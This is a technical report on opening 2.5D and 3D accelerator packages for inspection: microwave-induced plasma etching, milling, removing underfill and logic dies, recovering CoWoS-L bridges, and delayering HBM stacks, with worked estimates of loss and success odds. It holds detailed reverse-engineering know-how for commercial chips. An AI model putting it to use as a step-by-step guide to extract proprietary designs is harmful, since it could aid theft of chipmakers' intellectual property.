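MIP is the method that researchers have tried most on 2.5D packages. Tang designed it to be as selective as a plasma without exposing the chip to ions. The present oxygen-only version works in a repeating cycle:

1. A microwave generator feeds power into a small metal cavity. Argon flowing through a tube in the center becomes a plasma at ordinary air pressure, and the plasma splits the added oxygen into single atoms, called oxygen radicals.
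2. The gas leaves the tube as a narrow beam, which in Tang's prototype etched a circle about 4 mm wide. The radicals reach the package but the ions do not, so the etching is purely chemical.
3. A motorized stage moves the package under the beam. The radicals turn the epoxy at the surface into gas and leave the silica filler behind as a loose layer.
4. The silica would soon block the radicals, so the machine puts the package in a bath of deionized water and shakes the particles off with ultrasound.
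5. The machine dries the package and starts again on the fresh epoxy.

Tang's first version added carbon tetrafluoride, a source of fluorine, which loosened the silica so that the gas flow could blow it away. *Fast Etching of Molding Compound by an Ar/O2/CF4 Plasma* reports removing 350 µm of compound from above a small die in six minutes. The oxygen-only version is much slower, in order to protect the silicon, so the early times are a poor guide to how long it would take to open an accelerator package.

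The type of epoxy also affects the etching time. When Tang etched three commercial compounds with the fluorine mixture, one lost volume about five times more slowly than the other two under most settings. It contained only 2% more filler, so Tang thought the different epoxy was the most likely cause. The time an inspector measures on one maker's package may therefore not apply to another's.

Sources differ on how much attention the machine needs. A 3D InCites article by a sales engineer at the manufacturer calls it fully automatic. *Automation in Microwave-Induced Plasma Decapsulation Verification through Machine Learning* (2026) states that the process has traditionally needed constant manual monitoring. The paper describes a model, trained on images of packages, that stopped the etching once the whole die was visible.

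The manufacturer is JIACO Instruments, which Tang co-founded in 2014. More than 100 of its machines were in use by December 2025, according to Tibben (2025), *Microwave Induced Plasma (MIP) for sample preparation in semiconductor failure analysis*, so several laboratories could probably repeat an inspector's work. The company has also been involved in most of the research. Tang sat on the committee for Xu's thesis and co-wrote both the study by Sorrells and colleagues and *Oxygen-Based Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Epoxy Molding Compound Removal* (Tan, Zee and colleagues, 2023).

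Independent evidence is more limited, and the best of it comes from an experiment at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. In a thesis at Nanyang Technological University, *Enhanced sample preparation of advanced semiconductor device package with microwave induced plasma*, Tan (2024) tried conventional plasma, MIP and lasers on different compounds and reported several successful cases. The thesis is only partly independent, because Tan had published with Tang the year before.

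### How much of the surface underneath is lost

Molding compound is never equally thick everywhere, so any removal process reaches the surface underneath in some places before others. While the operator clears the thickest part, the process keeps attacking the areas already exposed, which is called overetching.

Suppose the thickness of the compound varies by *d* and the process removes compound at a rate *r*. The thinnest spot then lies bare for a time *d* ÷ *r* while the rest clears. If the selectivity is *S*, the bare surface erodes at a rate of *r* ÷ *S*. Multiplying the two gives the loss:

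loss of the protected surface ≈ variation in mold thickness ÷ selectivity

A hypothetical variation of 60 µm and a selectivity of 200 would give a loss of 60 µm ÷ 200 = 0.3 µm. The rate cancels out, so a fast process does no more harm than a slow one of the same selectivity if the operator stops on time. Stopping late adds to the loss, and a fast process leaves less time to react. In one of Tang's fluorine runs, the die came into view after four minutes, and by the fifth the plasma had visibly damaged its surface.

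Xu says oxygen-only MIP etches molding compound more than 1,000 times faster than it etches wires, pads, the protective top layer and the die. At that ratio, the same 60 µm variation would remove less than 0.06 µm of those materials. But Xu's own experiments were on silicon materials under fluorine, so an inspector should test the ratio on a spare part before relying on it.

Fluorine mixtures are much less selective. In the run just described, the plasma removed about 1,000 µm of compound in five minutes, or 200 µm per minute. Tang measured silicon etching at up to 20 µm per minute, though with a different gas mixture. The selectivity is therefore only about 10, and a 60 µm variation would remove 6 µm of silicon.

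Whether losing 6 µm matters depends on the surface. The back of a logic die is plain silicon, often hundreds of micrometers thick, and can easily lose that much. On the top of the interposer, the wiring is just under a thin protective layer, and losing 6 µm could remove both the layer and the wiring.

An operator can also reduce the loss by evening out the compound first. If a milling machine follows the package's curve and leaves a layer that varies by only 10 µm, even a selectivity of 10 keeps the loss to 1 µm. Heusinger-Jonda and Tang, both of JIACO, describe an MIP software function that makes a similar correction by running different numbers of cycles on different areas of a package, so that parts at different depths are exposed at the same time.

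### Opening a 2.5D module at GlobalFoundries

The experiment by Hunt and colleagues at GlobalFoundries shows why an operator might accept a slow process. Their five-die module had a break somewhere in a long chain of wiring around the interposer's edge. The engineers roughly located the break by measuring the capacitance from each end of the chain. They then had to uncover that stretch without harming the metal.

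They ruled out acid because the compound ended at the edge of the interposer, which made the area hard to mask, and the acid might have attacked the substrate beside it. Conventional oxygen plasma was too slow. Adding fluorine, and stopping occasionally to wash off the filler in an ultrasonic bath, cut the time to a few hours. But once the interposer was partly exposed, the fluorine etched the protective layer over the wiring and damaged the chain.

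Tang had dealt with this problem on small packages by using fluorine first and switching to oxygen alone near the end. Hunt and colleagues could not do the same because the compound was coming off the interposer's edge while it was still coming off the top, which left no single moment to switch.

A laser followed by MIP worked. The laser thinned the compound to 200 µm along one edge, and the plasma removed the rest in 12 cycles over about 11 hours, or roughly 17 µm and 55 minutes per cycle. The interposer's surface remained intact, including the protective layer over its metal. The process removed some of the solder mask, a polymer coating on the substrate, but masking and the path of the beam limited the loss.

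To find the exact position of the break, the engineers then soldered wires to the balls under the module and put it in an electron microscope with a large chamber. They kept the module whole because cutting it down might have cracked the interposer or changed the defect. They traced the break to a single link by scanning the electron beam over the chain and measuring the current it produced. A FIB cut through that link showed a manufacturing fault.

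All four authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which makes this the strongest independent support for MIP on an accelerator-like package, although one of them had earlier co-written a paper with Tang on underfill removal. The evidence comes from a single module, opened along one edge. Deeper compound would take much longer to remove. At the same pace, a gap as deep as a 720 µm memory stack would need about 43 cycles, or some 40 hours. The actual time would depend on the area, and a laser could shorten it only where there is room to aim the beam between the dies.

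### Opening an Nvidia Tesla P100

Biswas and colleagues, from the University of Florida and JIACO, tried MIP on a commercial accelerator, the Tesla P100, to find out how much of its internal wiring an attacker could reach. Repeated cycles of etching and washing removed the compound around the dies, including what filled the narrow gap between the graphics processor (GPU) and the HBM, and exposed the interposer at the bottom of the gap. Electron microscope images showed distinct patterns on the interposer's surface, some of which may have been connections just below it.

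The researchers state, based on microscope images, that the process did no damage. They leave electrical work on a running device to future research. The images are sufficient evidence for an inspector who wants to photograph the interposer, but they do not show that an opened P100 would still compute.

The plasma did not reach the microbumps under the dies. Biswas and colleagues explain that too little gas could enter the gap between the dies and the interposer to etch sideways. This is plausible because an HBM base die is about 10 mm wide, so radicals coming from its edge have to travel 5 mm to reach the center. If the gap is 25 µm high, that distance is 200 times the gap's height. The silica filler would also have to wash out through the same gap.

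JIACO's own publications are more positive about microbumps, but in those examples the operator first ground down to the bumps. Heusinger-Jonda and Tang show a package ground from the side until the bumps were just below the surface. The plasma then removed the underfill around them across a face more than 10 mm long. This works well for inspecting one row of joints, but the grinding destroys everything between the package's original edge and the ground face.

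Engineers at Nvidia, the equipment maker Allied High Tech Products and JIACO have since reached the joints from below, in Sanchez, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Advanced Package Sample Preparation Leveraging Precision CNC-based Milling*. According to Tibben's summary, the operator mills a small opening in the underside of the package and then uses MIP to remove the underfill inside it. One example exposed joints between the substrate and the interposer, and another exposed joints between the interposer and the GPU die. Most of the package stays whole, but the opening does not free a die, which requires breaking or removing every joint under the die. One way is to remove the silicon itself, for which JIACO now offers a fluorine version of MIP.

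### Stored data after opening

Opening a package can also destroy data stored only as electrical charge. Heusinger-Jonda and Tang report a test on a microSD card with several stacked memory dies and silver wires. The experimenters stored data on the card, removed compound from selected areas with MIP, and found the data intact when they read the card again. They used a recipe containing hydrogen because other methods tend to damage silver. Tang, Lohier and colleagues developed the silver-wire work with HIREX Engineering, a French company, and describe it in *Artifact-Free Decapsulation of Silver Wire Bonded Semiconductor Devices Using Microwave Induced Plasma* (2019).

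The result is encouraging, but it comes from the toolmaker and applies to a much simpler package. The test also used flash memory, which keeps its data without power. HBM is DRAM and loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so an inspector would be more interested in any serial number stored permanently on a die. Such a number might well survive the plasma, but reading it electrically also requires a working path through the bumps, interposer and substrate.

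## Laboratory experiments on separating logic dies from the interposer

After the molding compound is gone, microbumps and underfill still hold each die to the interposer. To see the logic die's circuits, an operator has to free the die, remove everything beneath it, or remove the die layer by layer from the back. In the Tesla P100 experiment, plasma could not reach far enough under the dies to loosen them.

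Much of the evidence on removing underfilled parts comes from circuit-board repair and police forensics. Underfill causes the same problem there, but the solder joints between a packaged chip and a board are many times taller than microbumps and allow much larger errors.

### Why heat alone rarely frees a die

Solder melts at about 220 °C, but cured underfill only softens at that temperature. Bob Wettermann, who heads a repair company in Chicago, explains in SMT007 Magazine (2018) that a repair machine's suction nozzle cannot lift an underfilled part even after the solder melts. The technician has to twist and pry the part off, which can scratch the board or tear off pads.

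In *Un-fill electronics packaging material*, Soh (2024) tried several tools at Nanyang Technological University on parts whose underfill was not designed to be removed. A semi-automatic repair station worked only if the underfill's bond was weak. A hot air gun worked when Soh also pushed the part sideways.

How easily a chip can be removed depends heavily on how far the underfill has cured. In the IBM patent application *Multi-chip Module With Rework Capability*, Gaynes, Gelorme and Nah (2016) call conventional cured underfill "intractable". They propose curing it to only about 30% until the chips have passed their tests, so that a technician can still remove a faulty one with ordinary repair equipment. The manufacturer then finishes the cure with more heat, so an inspector would receive the package with its underfill already fully cured.

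The force needed also grows with the bonded area. If softened underfill still resists with 1 newton per square millimeter, a chip 10 mm square would need 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. A logic die of 830 mm² would need 830 newtons, about the weight of 85 kg, and that much force on the edge of a brittle die could easily break it.

Heating also bends the package. In *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*, Yip, Tsai and colleagues measured a CoWoS test package with two interposers on a substrate 85 mm square. It bowed by 198 µm at 25 °C and by 153 µm in the opposite direction at 250 °C. The total change of about 350 µm is more than ten times the height of a microbump.

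Temperature-cycling tests suggest where cracks would begin. In a second version of that package, the underfill between the interposer and substrate cracked at the interposer's corners within 200 cycles. In *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package*, Jung, Pham and colleagues (2025) found a similar crack between a logic die and the interposer, at the die's corner. Operators should check both places with acoustic microscopy before and after heating a package.

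### What each route saves and destroys

An operator can use any of four routes or combine them. The last column of the table is based partly on the cycling tests, because stress tends to concentrate at corners and edges regardless of its cause.

| Route | What it saves | What it destroys | Where cracks are likeliest to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, soften and shear | The die and most of the interposer, if it works | The joints, and any pads that tear off | Die corners; wherever a tool presses |
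| Remove the substrate and interposer from below | All the dies, held together by molding compound | The substrate, interposer and joints | Die corners, as their support comes off |
| Remove the die from above | The interposer and substrate | The die, except for images taken on the way | The thinned die; the interposer in the gaps between dies |
| Cut the package into pieces first | Most of each die, in pieces that are easier to level | A strip along each cut, and the wiring that crosses it | The sawn edges |

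Working from below looks most promising for an inspector with only one package, because it preserves every die and exposes the underside of each memory stack.

### Heat, softening and shear

The operator first clears the molding compound from around the die and warms the whole package evenly. A softening agent applied at the die's edges can weaken the underfill. Once the solder melts, the operator pushes the die sideways or lifts it, then lets everything cool and cleans off the remaining polymer.

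Softening agents, like plasma, do not reach every part of the joint. According to SMT007 Magazine's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile*, the hardened underfill blocks the liquid.

Repair machines often twist a part to break the bond, but a logic die on an interposer has little room to turn. Jung and colleagues write that the distance between logic and memory can be less than 100 µm. Their logic die measured 26 × 31 mm. If memory stacks sat 100 µm from its longer sides, it could turn only about 0.4° before a corner hit one. The operator could instead push the die parallel to the stacks, if the other two sides are clear, or remove the stacks first.

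The heat also affects neighboring dies. Wettermann describes how softened underfill can squeeze molten solder out of place beneath parts next to the one being repaired. All the dies on an interposer would reach about the same temperature, so the operator could disturb every joint in the module.

Some microbumps may not melt if their solder has turned entirely into copper-tin intermetallics. The push would then have to break them, and might also break the pads or silicon at either end. This method is risky for a full-size logic die and makes most sense on a spare package, or on a die that acoustic images show is already partly loose.

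### Removing the substrate and interposer from below

A method from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC gets around the narrow gap by taking off the substrate first. Shih and Duh (2008), in *Decapsulation Method for Flip Chips with Ceramics in Microelectronic Packaging*, describe it for flip chips, which are dies mounted face down, on ceramic substrates. A patent application naming Shih as inventor, United Microelectronics Corp's *Method for decapsulating package* (2008), gives the order of the steps:

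1. Remove the heat sink from the back of the chip.
2. Remove the substrate along with its solder balls.
3. Take off part of the underfill with a dry etch.
4. Take off the rest with a wet etch.
5. Heat the chip until its solder bumps melt, and remove the solder.

Heating is the last step, after the polymer holding the parts in place has been removed. Shih and Duh chose the temperature to suit the solder, which could be eutectic tin-lead, high-lead or lead-free. They wanted an alternative to manual grinding, which damaged the bumps and could crush a thin chip. They report that the cleaned chips were good enough for failure analysis and to take new solder.

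The order of steps should transfer to an accelerator, because removing one side exposes the underfill to attack over its whole area. Other parts of the method transfer less well. Ceramic differs chemically from the chip, whereas a silicon interposer is made of the same material as the die and is often only 50–100 µm thick. An accelerator also has several dies side by side, and without the interposer only molding compound holds them together, so an operator using this method should leave the compound in place. Melting will not remove microbumps that have become intermetallic, so those would need acid or polishing.

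Forensic examiners remove the board rather than the chip for similar reasons. In *Chip-off by Matter Subtraction*, Billard and Vidonne (2015) turned circuit boards over and milled them away from beneath memory chips in about 50 real cases, taking between half an hour and an hour for each. They kept heating as an alternative but found that epoxy sometimes held a chip to the board even after its solder had melted. *Tech Notes regarding Chip-off via Material Removal*, from the digital evidence working group SWGDE, describes grinding the board away instead. The examiner fixes the chip to a flat holder with wax, grinds with coarse and then fine discs, and stops every 15–20 seconds to check that the surface is level.

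Keeping the cut level is much harder on an accelerator. Billard and Vidonne warn that even a very small error in the cutter's angle can destroy a chip. Across a die 29 mm wide, a tilt of 0.1° changes the depth by about 50 µm, twice the height of a 25 µm microbump. The milling machine they describe moves in steps of 50 µm, so a single step could cut through the whole microbump layer.

An operator would therefore use mechanical tools for most of the material and chemistry for the rest. With the package face down on a flat holder, a mill can remove the solder balls and most of the substrate. The C4 joints and their underfill come off next, followed by the interposer's silicon. Because the interposer's wiring is on the side nearest the dies, a selective silicon etch stops at a layer of oxide and copper. The operator can photograph this layer before removing it. Oxygen plasma can then reach the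 underfill around the microbumps from the interposer side.

Han, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing*, report a process that suits these changes of material. It uses a plasma of argon and oxygen to remove polymer, and adds carbon tetrafluoride to remove bulk silicon. The process left copper pads and silicon dioxide intact, and the researchers say it avoids the stress and unintended damage of conventional plasma etching.

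An operator who etches through an interposer reaches copper and oxide, so the result is directly useful. Silicon nitride may fare worse, since fluorine attacked it in Tang's earlier work. Two of the researchers work at Intel and the other two at JIACO, so a laboratory without a stake in the product should repeat the test.

The silicon etch would probably be slow over a large area. Tang's fastest rate for silicon was 20 µm per minute. At that rate, removing 100 µm of silicon from a 2,500 mm² interposer with a beam 4 mm wide would take about 17 hours, based on about 200 beam positions at five minutes each. Grinding away the first 75 µm would reduce this to about four hours, if the interposer were flat enough to grind that far.

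### Removing the logic die from above

An operator can also use a silicon etch from the top, which destroys the die but preserves the interposer. The operator grinds the back of the die until little silicon remains, then etches away the rest, stopping at the oxide around the transistors. The operator then removes the wiring layers one by one, photographing each, until only the microbumps are left.

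The process destroys the die, but the images preserve its layout. They may be as useful to an inspector as the die itself if each layer comes off evenly enough to photograph.

Wet chemicals can treat the whole die at once. In *Simple and Effective Technique of Backside Deprocessing of Thin Flip Chip Package*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2013) etched thin flip chips from the back at high temperature without the usual grinding. They compared two alkalis, potassium hydroxide and tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), and found that TMAH left a very even surface without damage or residue. A full-thickness logic die has far more silicon to remove, so an operator would probably still grind it first.

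The equipment maker Veeco (2018) compares several silicon etchants. It lists TMAH as slow and, at high concentration, toxic. Another etchant works well and spares oxide and copper, but leaves potassium behind. This contamination can ruin a working circuit, but it matters little if the inspector only wants photographs. Mixtures of hydrofluoric and nitric acid are fast but poorly selective. Veeco's own process starts with one of these mixtures to remove grinding marks and even out the silicon, then finishes with a selective etchant.

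These chemicals all attack other exposed silicon, including the tops of the memory stacks, so the operator has to mask it. Molding compound left between the dies helps shield the interposer.

Repair shops do a coarser version of this when they cut an underfilled part off a board. SMT007 Magazine describes a mill with height sensors to stop the cutter and a vacuum fixture to hold the board flat. It suggests a laser instead if the board or part is badly warped. Forcing a warped accelerator flat in such a fixture would stress the interposer, so it would be safer for the tool to follow the package's shape.

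### Cutting the package into pieces first

SWGDE advises examiners to leave 3–6 mm of circuit board around a chip when they cut it out, so that the saw never touches the chip. Dies less than 100 µm apart leave no room for that margin. Many saw blades are wider than the gap and would remove a strip from the edge of at least one die. The saw would also cut the interposer's wiring between the dies.

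In return, the operator gets flatter pieces. For a smooth, shallow curve, the bow shrinks with the square of the width, so a piece a quarter as wide bows only a sixteenth as much. If a 60 mm package bows by 100 µm, a 15 mm piece should bow by about 6 µm. A piece from near the edge will sit at a slant, so the operator has to level it before grinding.

The pieces may change shape, because cutting releases stress and polishing adds more. At a 2025 meeting of failure analysts, Susan Li of the chip company Marvell said this added stress was a particular difficulty with 2.5D and 3D packages. *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) mentions making small delaminations on purpose so that the area of interest can relax. An inspector who did this would have to record it, because somebody could later mistake the gaps for signs of rework.

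Cracks can cause the same confusion. *Backside Analysis–Driven Root Cause Confirmation of Sample FA Cases* (2026) describes several stacked-die failures in which examining the backs of the dies helped analysts distinguish original cracks from those they had caused. An inspector could photograph the die backs before and after each cut to help make the same distinction.

### Why warpage matters

A flat cut through a bent package crosses more than one layer, as does a flat slice of its X-ray scan. Suppose the package is a disc of radius *R*, shaped like a shallow bowl. At a distance *r* from the center, each layer is *w*(*r*/*R*)² higher than at the center, where *w* is the height difference between the center and the edge.

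A flat cut meets a layer of thickness *t* only where this height falls within a range of *t*. The height runs from 0 to *w* in proportion to *r*², and so does the area of the disc inside that distance. The result is simple:

share of the area exposed = layer thickness ÷ bow = *t* ÷ *w*

This holds when the layer is thinner than the bow and the cut is at a suitable depth. With a bow of 100 µm, a flat cut can expose a 70 µm layer of C4 bumps over 70% of the area. It can expose a 25 µm layer of microbumps over 25%, and a 1 µm wiring layer over 1%. On a disc of 2,500 mm², that 1% could be a ring about 20 mm from the center and 0.2 mm wide.

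Yip and colleagues measured a larger bow, 198 µm at room temperature. With that bow, a flat cut would expose a 70 µm layer over roughly a third of the area, although the formula is only approximate for a square package like theirs. The other version of their package, with blank silicon in place of half the memory stacks, bowed by 250 µm, so two packages of the same size may need different cuts.

A more reliable package can be less flat. Jung and colleagues stopped the underfill from cracking by using a different underfill and a softer lid adhesive, but these changes made the package bow more.

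Nvidia engineers have tried to solve the problem by varying the depth of the cut. Yuan, Halteh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milling Guided by a 3D Digital Twin for Large-Area Deprocessing*, keep a three-dimensional computer model of the package and update it as they remove material:

1. A camera takes frequent images of the surface from above.
2. Software identifies which layer or interface is visible at each point.
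3. The system updates the model and works out how much to remove from each place.
4. A milling machine cuts to a different depth in each place, and the cycle repeats.

The team used this method to expose the C4 bumps uniformly over about 2,500 mm², the area of a three-reticle interposer. A flat cut on a package that size with a 100 µm bow would miss almost a third of the layer, according to the formula. The repeated imaging is especially valuable because a package can change shape as material is removed, which would make an initial map unreliable.

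An inspector would find this harder. All seven authors work at Nvidia, which can consult the designs of its own products, but an outsider would have to build the first model from X-ray scans. The C4 layer is also an easier target than the microbumps. It is 70 µm thick, so it can tolerate cutting errors of a few tens of micrometers, but errors that large would take a cutter right through the microbumps above the interposer.

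Yuan and colleagues used a focused ion beam (FIB) instead of the mill for wiring layers inside a die, and varied the dose from place to place. They tested this on an uneven region of a die. Covering a full-size logic die would take much longer, so an inspector might choose a few regions that help identify the design, such as memory blocks.

### Recovering bridges from CoWoS-L

Nvidia's GB100, which uses CoWoS-L, has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*. Oxygen plasma removes the molded body of its interposer but leaves the silicon bridges, which a silicon etch destroys without removing the body.

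Hu and colleagues describe an interposer with a wiring layer on each face and the bridges and copper columns between them. An operator working from below would mill off the substrate, the C4 bumps and the lower wiring layer to reach the backs of the bridges. The operator would then photograph and number the bridges before using oxygen plasma to clear the compound around each one.

The upper wiring layer still connects the bridges to the dies at this stage and should hold them in position, but the ultrasonic baths between rounds of plasma may shake them loose. Clearing and lifting one bridge at a time would therefore be safer.

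The effect of oxygen plasma also depends on the type of bridge. TSMC makes one version with copper lines as narrow as 0.8 µm in silicate glass, which the plasma should not damage. The other version has lines at least 2 µm wide in a polyimide-based polymer, which the plasma would attack once it reached the bridge's wiring. An operator who does not know which version is present should stop before the plasma reaches the wiring and test one bridge before continuing.

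A freed bridge is much easier to examine than a whole interposer because it bows less. If a 50 mm wide interposer bows by 100 µm, a 5 mm wide bridge should bow by only about 1 µm. The copper layers in TSMC's bridges are 2.0–2.3 µm thick, so a carefully leveled flat cut could expose one of them across the whole bridge.

Cutting the package up first is a poor choice here because a bridge spans the gap between two dies. A saw that follows the gap cuts the bridge in half, and keeping it whole would mean cutting through the dies on either side.

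Electrical tests cannot easily replace this work because the solder balls give no direct access to the connections between dies (*EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis*, 2025). To learn how two dies were wired together, an inspector has to image the bridge itself.

Intel's EMIB packaging uses bridges instead of an interposer. Intel (2025) describes gluing each bridge into a cavity in the substrate and building layers of insulation and metal over it. If an operator removes the dies from above, the bridges stay in the substrate. An operator who grinds from below will reach the bridges before the die joints, and has to stop there to save the bridges.

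## Laboratory experiments on solder-joined memory stacks

After the logic die is detached, most of the package's silicon is still in the memory stacks. Each stack has eight to sixteen DRAM dies on a base die, with microbumps and cured polymer in every gap. To see the layout of a die in the middle, an operator has to remove the dies on one side of it, pull the stack apart, or cut across the stack.

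Dies and the gaps between them have shrunk as memory makers fit more dies into nearly the same height. Chalise and Cahill (2023), in *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory*, measured an older HBM2 stack with four DRAM dies. The top die was about 120 µm thick, the three below it 75–80 µm, and the gaps about 65 µm. For current products, analysts cited by TrendForce estimate roughly 50 µm per die in a stack of twelve and about 30 µm in a stack of sixteen. Samsung gives a gap of 7 µm for its twelve-die HBM3E. The two twelve-die figures are consistent, because twelve 7 µm gaps in a 720 µm stack leave an average of 49 µm for each of the thirteen dies.

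The dies within a stack may also differ in thickness. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Explores New HBM4 Packaging* (2026) describes tests of stacks with thicker upper dies and narrower gaps, partly because very thin dies are more vulnerable to shock. An operator should therefore measure the layers in each type of stack before deciding how deep to grind.

Memory makers stack the dies face to back, as *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) notes. The test stack in *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* had copper pillars on the front of each die and matching pads on its thinned back, so the fronts pointed down. If commercial stacks have the same orientation, an operator reaches the back of each die first when working from the top and its circuits first when working from below.

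| Approach | What an inspector can read of the DRAM dies | What an inspector can read of the base die |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dies one at a time from the top | The full layout of each die in turn, saved as photographs | The back first, then the circuits from behind |
| Heat or soften the stack and lift the dies apart | Both sides of every die that comes off whole | The back, and the circuit side once the interposer is gone |
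| Cut a vertical section | Every die, but only edge-on | Both sides, as thin lines |
| Cut a diagonal section | A narrow strip of each layer in every die | A narrow strip of each layer |

### Taking the stack off the interposer whole

Chalise and Cahill, at the University of Illinois, needed whole stacks to measure how heat moves through them. They took two from an ordinary graphics card in three steps:

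1. They melted the solder between the interposer and the substrate and removed the interposer with the processor and memory still attached.
2. They cut the interposer to separate the memory stacks from the processor.
3. They ground away the interposer left under each stack until the base die appeared.

This is direct evidence that a laboratory can isolate a real HBM stack with common tools. The process also exposes the underside of the base die without removing any DRAM. However, the wiring on that side is thin, and a grinder that has cut through the microbumps could easily remove some of it. An inspector who wants to read the base die should stop grinding while still in the underfill and remove the rest of it with plasma.

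The researchers then scanned a stack with X-rays at 1 µm per pixel. The TSVs were clear in the top and bottom dies but smeared in the middle ones, and the positions of the layer edges were uncertain by about 5 µm. That error matters little for an 80 µm die but is a sixth of the thickness of a 30 µm die.

They also used X-ray fluorescence, which identifies elements by the energies of the X-rays a sample emits when other X-rays hit it. They detected copper, tin, nickel, tungsten, gold, titanium and tantalum through the top of the stack. They warn that the measured amounts are unreliable because the stack absorbs more of the signal from deeper elements. An inspector could still use the method to compare two stacks of the same construction before cutting either.

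### Removing the dies from the top

Once the stack is loose, the operator can grind and etch down through it:

1. The operator fixes the stack to a flat holder with the base die at the bottom. The dies underneath support the top one, so no thin die has to stand on its own.
2. The operator removes the top die from behind in the same way as a logic die, by grinding, etching the silicon and stripping the wiring, with a photograph of each layer.
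3. Oxygen plasma removes the polymer below, and acid or polishing removes the microbumps.
4. The back of the next die comes into view, with its copper pads and the ends of its TSVs. The operator photographs this too and starts again.

This order avoids the problem that stopped the plasma in the Tesla P100 experiment. Once the upper die is gone, the plasma has to travel down through only 7–15 µm of polymer, instead of 5 mm sideways through a narrow gap. In the GlobalFoundries experiment, each cycle of plasma and washing removed about 17 µm of molding compound. One or two cycles might therefore clear a gap in a memory stack, although the time would depend on the area and the polymer.

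A silicon etchant that does not remove copper or oxide will leave the TSVs standing above the surface, and the operator has to polish them flat before continuing.

Keeping the cut level is harder still, because a tilt of 0.1° across a die 10.5 mm wide changes the depth by about 18 µm, more than half the thickness of a 30 µm die. Bending is a smaller problem once the stack is separate. If a 60 mm package has a 100 µm bow, a piece 10.5 mm wide should bow by only about 3 µm. That is still thicker than a single wiring layer, so the operator may need to polish some areas longer than others.

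The closest experiments come from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and they used an ordinary stacked package rather than HBM. Kor, Liu and colleagues (2015) state in *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package* that lasers, mechanical tools and chemicals can together expose a very large, thin die in a stack. But packages warped and dies cracked as analysts exposed each one. The team therefore studied how to reach each of the four dies in a package while keeping it sound enough for failure analysis. Kor, Liu and Gan (2020) followed up with *Sample Preparation for Deprocessing of 3D Multi-Die Stacked Package*, which covers the next step, removing the layers of one thin die inside the stack.

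The dies that the Nanyang team called very thin were 100 µm thick. The stiffness of a flat plate varies with the cube of its thickness, so a 50 µm die is an eighth as stiff, and a 30 µm die about one thirty-seventh. The warping and cracking that the team faced could therefore be worse in a current HBM stack, at least wherever a die loses its support. But a crack matters less to an inspector than to a failure analyst, because photographs still show the layout if the pieces stay in place.

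Removing a die can also change the shape of what is left. The program of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) includes a study by Chris Richardson and Skylar Fox of how a processor relaxes when an operator mechanically removes chiplets. If a memory stack behaves similarly, the operator would have to level it again after removing each die.

Specialists at the same symposium debated how to keep thin layers flat. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, panelists favored combining dry etching with mechanical polishing. They also recommended inspecting the sample repeatedly and covering delicate areas with a sacrificial material. They were concerned that removing layers with a laser gives inconsistent results and can cause damage.

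A fluorocarbon film could protect soft solder and copper while the operator works on the harder silicon beside them. At an IEEE (2024) symposium in Singapore, Chih-Ming Lee, Hsiu-Pin Chen and colleagues presented a way to deposit such a film in a reactive ion etcher, a plasma machine that normally removes material. They applied it to the analysis of TSVs, microbumps and hybrid bonds in 3D stacks. The film would add carbon and fluorine to the surface, so an inspector should take any chemical samples before depositing it. The operator would still have to keep a dozen thin dies level.

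Acid is another option for removing the polymer, if the operator can limit how long it touches the dies. *Innovative Decapsulation Methodology for Multi-Stacked Die Devices* (2026) describes cutting a cavity with a laser before applying acid to packages with three levels of dies. This shortened the exposure to acid by 98.9% and stopped damage to the bond pads. The result is weak evidence about removing the polymer inside a memory stack, because these were ordinary packages with wires running from the dies, and the acid did not have to reach the center of a narrow gap.

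### The odds of getting through a stack

Even a small risk at each die adds up when the operator has to remove many in a row. Suppose the operator gets usable photographs of a die and safely reaches the next one 95% of the time. This figure is hypothetical, since the published experiments do not give a success rate for HBM. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through twelve dies is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times:

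0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54%

The chance is 66% for eight dies and 44% for sixteen. To have a 90% chance of getting through twelve, the operator would need to succeed 99.1% of the time at each die.

An operator who fails partway down the stack still has the record of the dies above. With a 95% chance of success per die, an operator who has to stop at the first failure will record an average of 8.7 of the twelve DRAM dies. If the dies all have the same design, that may be enough to identify the memory. The risk matters more for the base die, which the operator reaches last when working from the top. Working from below avoids most of this risk because it exposes the base die first.

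Failures may not be independent. A badly leveled stack can spoil several dies in a row, while an operator who has practiced on the same product may improve with each die. Measuring the success rate on spare stacks would be better than assuming one.

Failure analysts would like to avoid sample preparation altogether. *ISTFA 2025 System in Package (SIP) User Group* (2026), in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, reports that Wen Qiu of AMD led a discussion of ways to locate defects in HBM stacks without it. Such methods would help an analyst find a faulty connection, but an inspector who needs to compare circuit layouts would still have to expose the dies.

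### Lifting the dies apart

Separating the dies intact would preserve much more. An inspector could then examine both sides of each die and keep the dies for another laboratory to check. In principle, the operator would soften the polymer with heat or a chemical, melt the solder, slide off the top die, clean it and repeat for the next one.

Methods that sometimes work on circuit boards are harder to use on memory stacks. Melting the solder does not release the polymer, and microbumps that have turned into intermetallics will not melt at soldering temperatures. A stack joined without solder would have no bumps to melt.

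Chemicals have to enter the stack from the sides, as they do under a logic die, but the gap is narrower. The center of a 10 mm wide die is 5 mm from the edge, about 700 times the height of a 7 µm gap. Acid could eventually work inward, but it would attack the edges of the dies for much longer than the center. 3D InCites describes microwave-induced plasma clearing polymer between side-by-side dies, where the plasma can enter from above. It can't do that inside a stack.

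The force needed to slide a die is also a problem. At the resistance assumed for the logic die, sliding a 10.5 × 9.5 mm DRAM die would take about 100 newtons. The operator would have to apply this force to the edge of the die, which has an area of only about half a square millimeter if the die is 50 µm thick. The pressure there would be about 190 newtons per square millimeter, and a slight misalignment could chip the edge or buckle the die.

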